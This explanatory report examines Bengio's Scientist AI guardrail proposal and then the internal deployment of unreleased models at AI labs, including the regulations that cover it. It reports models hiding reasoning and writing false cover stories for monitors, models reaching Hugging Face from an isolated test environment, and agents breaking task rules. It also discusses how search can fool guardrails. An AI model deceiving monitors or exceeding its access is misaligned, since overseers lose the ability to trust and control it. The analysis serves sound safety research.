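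The argument for a small $C$ is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident. Soubki and colleagues showed that an unrewarded trait can spread this way when it accompanies good answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

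Training might also produce a predictor with a hidden search process and goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor can do harm only by giving coordinated wrong answers about harm, and that the theorem counts these answers whatever their cause. They also expect the Explainer's written reasoning to expose many hidden motives, but accept that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words. A weaker result holds even if training can't reliably avoid dangerous predictors along the way. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the guarded posterior is safe.

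### When classifying moves becomes choosing them

A few lines of code can turn a program that only estimates the probability of winning from a chess position into part of a system that plays chess. The code runs the program on the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The predictor itself is unchanged. Veedrac's short script turned a question-answering model into an agent in a similar way.

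Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Bengio agreed that asking the predictor which actions would achieve a goal produces a policy for acting, and he intends to build agents this way. Their advantage over today's agents would be that people write the goal into code they can inspect, and the predictor gives an honest estimate of each action's harm.

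That estimate must also stay accurate when an agent searches through many plans. Bengio warned that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. As with automated searches against a fixed test, this becomes more likely the more plans the agent tries. Bengio's remedy is to have the predictor report a confidence level with each estimate and to reject plans when confidence is low. This should catch many errors, but an intensive search will also tend to find plans for which the predictor gives a wrong estimate with high confidence.

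The predictor's knowledge of people could also be used to turn it into an agent. To explain human behaviour, it has to model liars, salespeople and generals. Bengio and colleagues argue that predicting an agent differs from being one, just as a historian can explain a conspiracy without joining it. Yet they note that, in principle, anyone can recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from an accurate Scientist AI by asking it suitable questions. They offer this as evidence that the design loses no ability, but it also means that a user with unrestricted access could rebuild the imitator the design was meant to replace.

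Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave, and would use a second copy of the system to block harmful questions. These restrictions protect against misuse only while the developer controls access.

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the method has practical and theoretical flaws, and that even a successful Scientist AI would lead to the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

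LawZero, which is developing the predictor, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out questions designed to deceive the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. So the argument doesn't yet extend to the agents that Bengio hopes to build.

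### A test of coherence

The July 2026 safety paper contains no experiments, though LawZero has proposed some. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran an early related test on seven existing language models, none of them trained as a Scientist AI. Potash asked each model for the probability of a claim, then separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that a source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is not. The model should then give the claim a probability of 78%.

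The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. The average gap was widest on questions that linked several claims and described the sources' reliability only in words, where it reached 0.80 in log-odds for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. A guardrail's questions about harm would often be of this kind.

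In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. A guardrail could still use the check to flag doubtful estimates without knowing the right answer.

The test doesn't show whether the Scientist AI's training prevents hidden goals. A model that has a goal can still give consistent probabilities, and a deceptive model could give probabilities that are false but perfectly consistent with each other.

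### Influence without an incentive

Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle to act on its answer, so an oracle without influence would be useless. Both designs keep that influence. At the shopping centre, the counterfactual oracle's forecast lengthens the stop by 5 minutes and the self-consistent forecast lengthens it by 10, although neither predictor is rewarded for the delay.

The Scientist AI could at least reveal the effect, which ordinary retraining hides. It learns what would happen under each possible schedule, so the company could compare the schedules and decide to leave the time off.

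The guardrail wouldn't help here unless someone had listed longer stops as a harm. It also can't withhold every forecast that might hurt someone. An honest warning that a supplier may go bankrupt can drive away the supplier's remaining customers, but it may save those customers from losing money.

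## Powerful models kept for use inside their laboratories

LawZero is still building its predictor, but other AI companies already isolate some of their strongest models in a simpler way, by not releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system is past development and does real work for the company.

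### The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

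The argument for internal use is that releasing a model to the public looks reckless if its developers can't control it, and in the companies' own tests the models have been difficult or impossible to control. The company could still use such a model for research, and outsiders could benefit through products for business, science or mathematics.

However, some reasons for not releasing a model are also reasons for not using it. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The employees who work with such a model every day are the first people it could mislead. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

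Keeping a model internal therefore helps a great deal if a company is worried about misuse by outsiders, but if it is worried about what the model itself may do, internal use mainly changes where that happens. This fits the Anthropic spokesperson's remark that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's reply concerned releases, which new safety requirements could slow.

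Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the incentive to put profits first, since a model that speeds up a company's research is valuable even if nobody can buy access to it. The sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how many employees hold each view.

### Fewer users and fewer copies

Suppose 100 million people use a public model, and one in a million wants its help with a serious attack. That makes 100 people. If the company restricts the model to 5,000 employees and the same rate applies, the chance that even one of them wants such help is only about 1 in 200. The company also knows who its employees are, but it may know very little about its customers.

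Keeping a model internal also prevents mass copying. Competitors can't train their own models on its answers, and the public can't download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The company can also shut down a model that exists only on its own servers, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights. Someone could still steal the weights, so this protection depends on the company's security.

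These benefits last only as long as the company keeps to its decision. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The company had announced the model's hacking abilities in April. By June the public had access to Mythos and Fable models. The Trump administration used export controls to force their removal, as the Center for American Progress recounts. The public version may have differed from the one Anthropic first withheld.

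### More permissions and fewer safeguards

Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which companies often use for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can change its standing instructions, so a badly written one could accidentally direct the model towards a harmful goal.

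An internal model can have permission to act, receive the results of its actions and connect to other systems, all at the same time. Keeping the model internal limits who can use it, but the laboratory decides separately what the model is allowed to do. For the model's own mistakes, the amount of work it does matters more than the number of users. If 5,000 employees each run 20 copies, 100,000 copies are working on the company's systems.

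A model can affect outsiders before anyone puts it to work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems from an isolated test environment while trying to do well on the test (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*).

Internal use also removes outside pressure to fix a model's faults. When a public model behaves badly, users complain, independent researchers investigate, and the company often improves it. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can't reliably find out which models a company uses internally, what those models can do or whether staff follow the company's safety rules. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data.

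### How a model's work leaves the building

Code is the largest documented output of these models. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. That figure is nearly a year old, and it doesn't show who decided what to build or who checked the code.

Checking a model's code matters because the model can write so much of it. Suppose a model writes 9,000 of the 10,000 code changes a company accepts each week. If one in 1,000 of the model's changes contains a serious flaw and reviewers catch 95% of those, about 23 flaws a year still get through. Some may end up in products that customers use, even if no customer has ever had access to the model.

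Research results also leave the laboratory. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for over 150 years. OpenAI has also used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because others can check a proof without trusting the model that found it. A new method for training AI is harder to judge, since it may improve every test score and still have effects that nobody measured.

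AI's share of research is also harder to quantify than its share of code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but these goals don't measure how much research AI does now.

An unreleased model can also supply training data. In April 2025 Meta said it had used Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had not released, as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models it released. The public could examine the smaller models but not Behemoth. A student model that starts from the same weights as its teacher can inherit traits that don't show in the data.

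The model may also help design its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei's description of Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". They argue that internal use determines which products will exist and how soon. A company could keep one model internal indefinitely and still sell a later model that the first helped build. Agents that do the training may also break the rules of the task, as some did when they had ten hours to train a small model.

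Some internal uses reach the public immediately. Elon Musk wrote that Grok, his company's AI model, would process every post and video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to select what each user would find interesting. The model would then affect what users see even if they had no access to it. Their reactions could also become data for its next version.

### What the rules require before release

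Most product rules take effect when a product reaches customers. As of December 2026, three sets of rules also cover internal use to some extent. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a state law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to help demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment by six companies, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

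| Rules | Before or at release | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a report that summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Follow the company's own published framework; send the state summaries of any internal-use risk assessments |
| EU code | Complete a full risk assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office | Run lighter checks throughout the model's life |
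| White House accord | No separate step for release | Maintain controls, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check them |

None of the three requires a company to get a government's permission before it releases a model or starts using one internally.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The duties in the table fall mainly on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't require a public report. But a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. It must also cover the risk that an internal model will get around oversight. As Kwon and Casper note, the law doesn't define "extensively", and the company chooses its own risk thresholds.

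The summaries for the state are confidential and due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. A company that updates its internal model every week would go through about 13 versions between summaries. Kwon and Casper add that the state receives no underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries.

Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, even if it happened during internal use, but the definition is narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody and did less than \$1 billion of damage, the incident would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer to escape controls. The deception would also have to materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act,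 signed in December 2025, also covers extensive internal use and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

The safety chapter of the EU code applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. Its signatories promise a safety framework that covers the models they are developing or using as well as those on the market. They choose when to run lighter checks, based for example on elapsed time, computing power or the number of people with access, and worrying results can lead to a full assessment. The code also requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market and in some later cases, such as before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories must also submit their report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

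Suppose a company trains four models in a year, uses each to help build the next, and releases only the fourth. The code clearly requires a full assessment of the fourth before its release. The first three may get only the lighter checks, even though they helped shape the fourth.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act, which is the law behind the code, covers internal deployment at all. Kwon and Casper see grounds for coverage because the Act includes systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. A company could argue that the exemption covers a model that designs other models, but the argument would be weaker if the same model also wrote software for the company's products.

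The White House accord covers both training and deployment, so in principle it applies to a model that never leaves the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed it, agreeing that their models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Three of them had already disclosed such incidents during testing. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

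*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one as promised and still release a model, or use it internally for months, before the auditor reports anything.

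A separate federal framework for reviewing models before release might restrict internal use more directly. The Trump administration has not published it, and participation is voluntary. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review, during which the company would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access. But a company that did not plan to release a model would have little reason to submit it.
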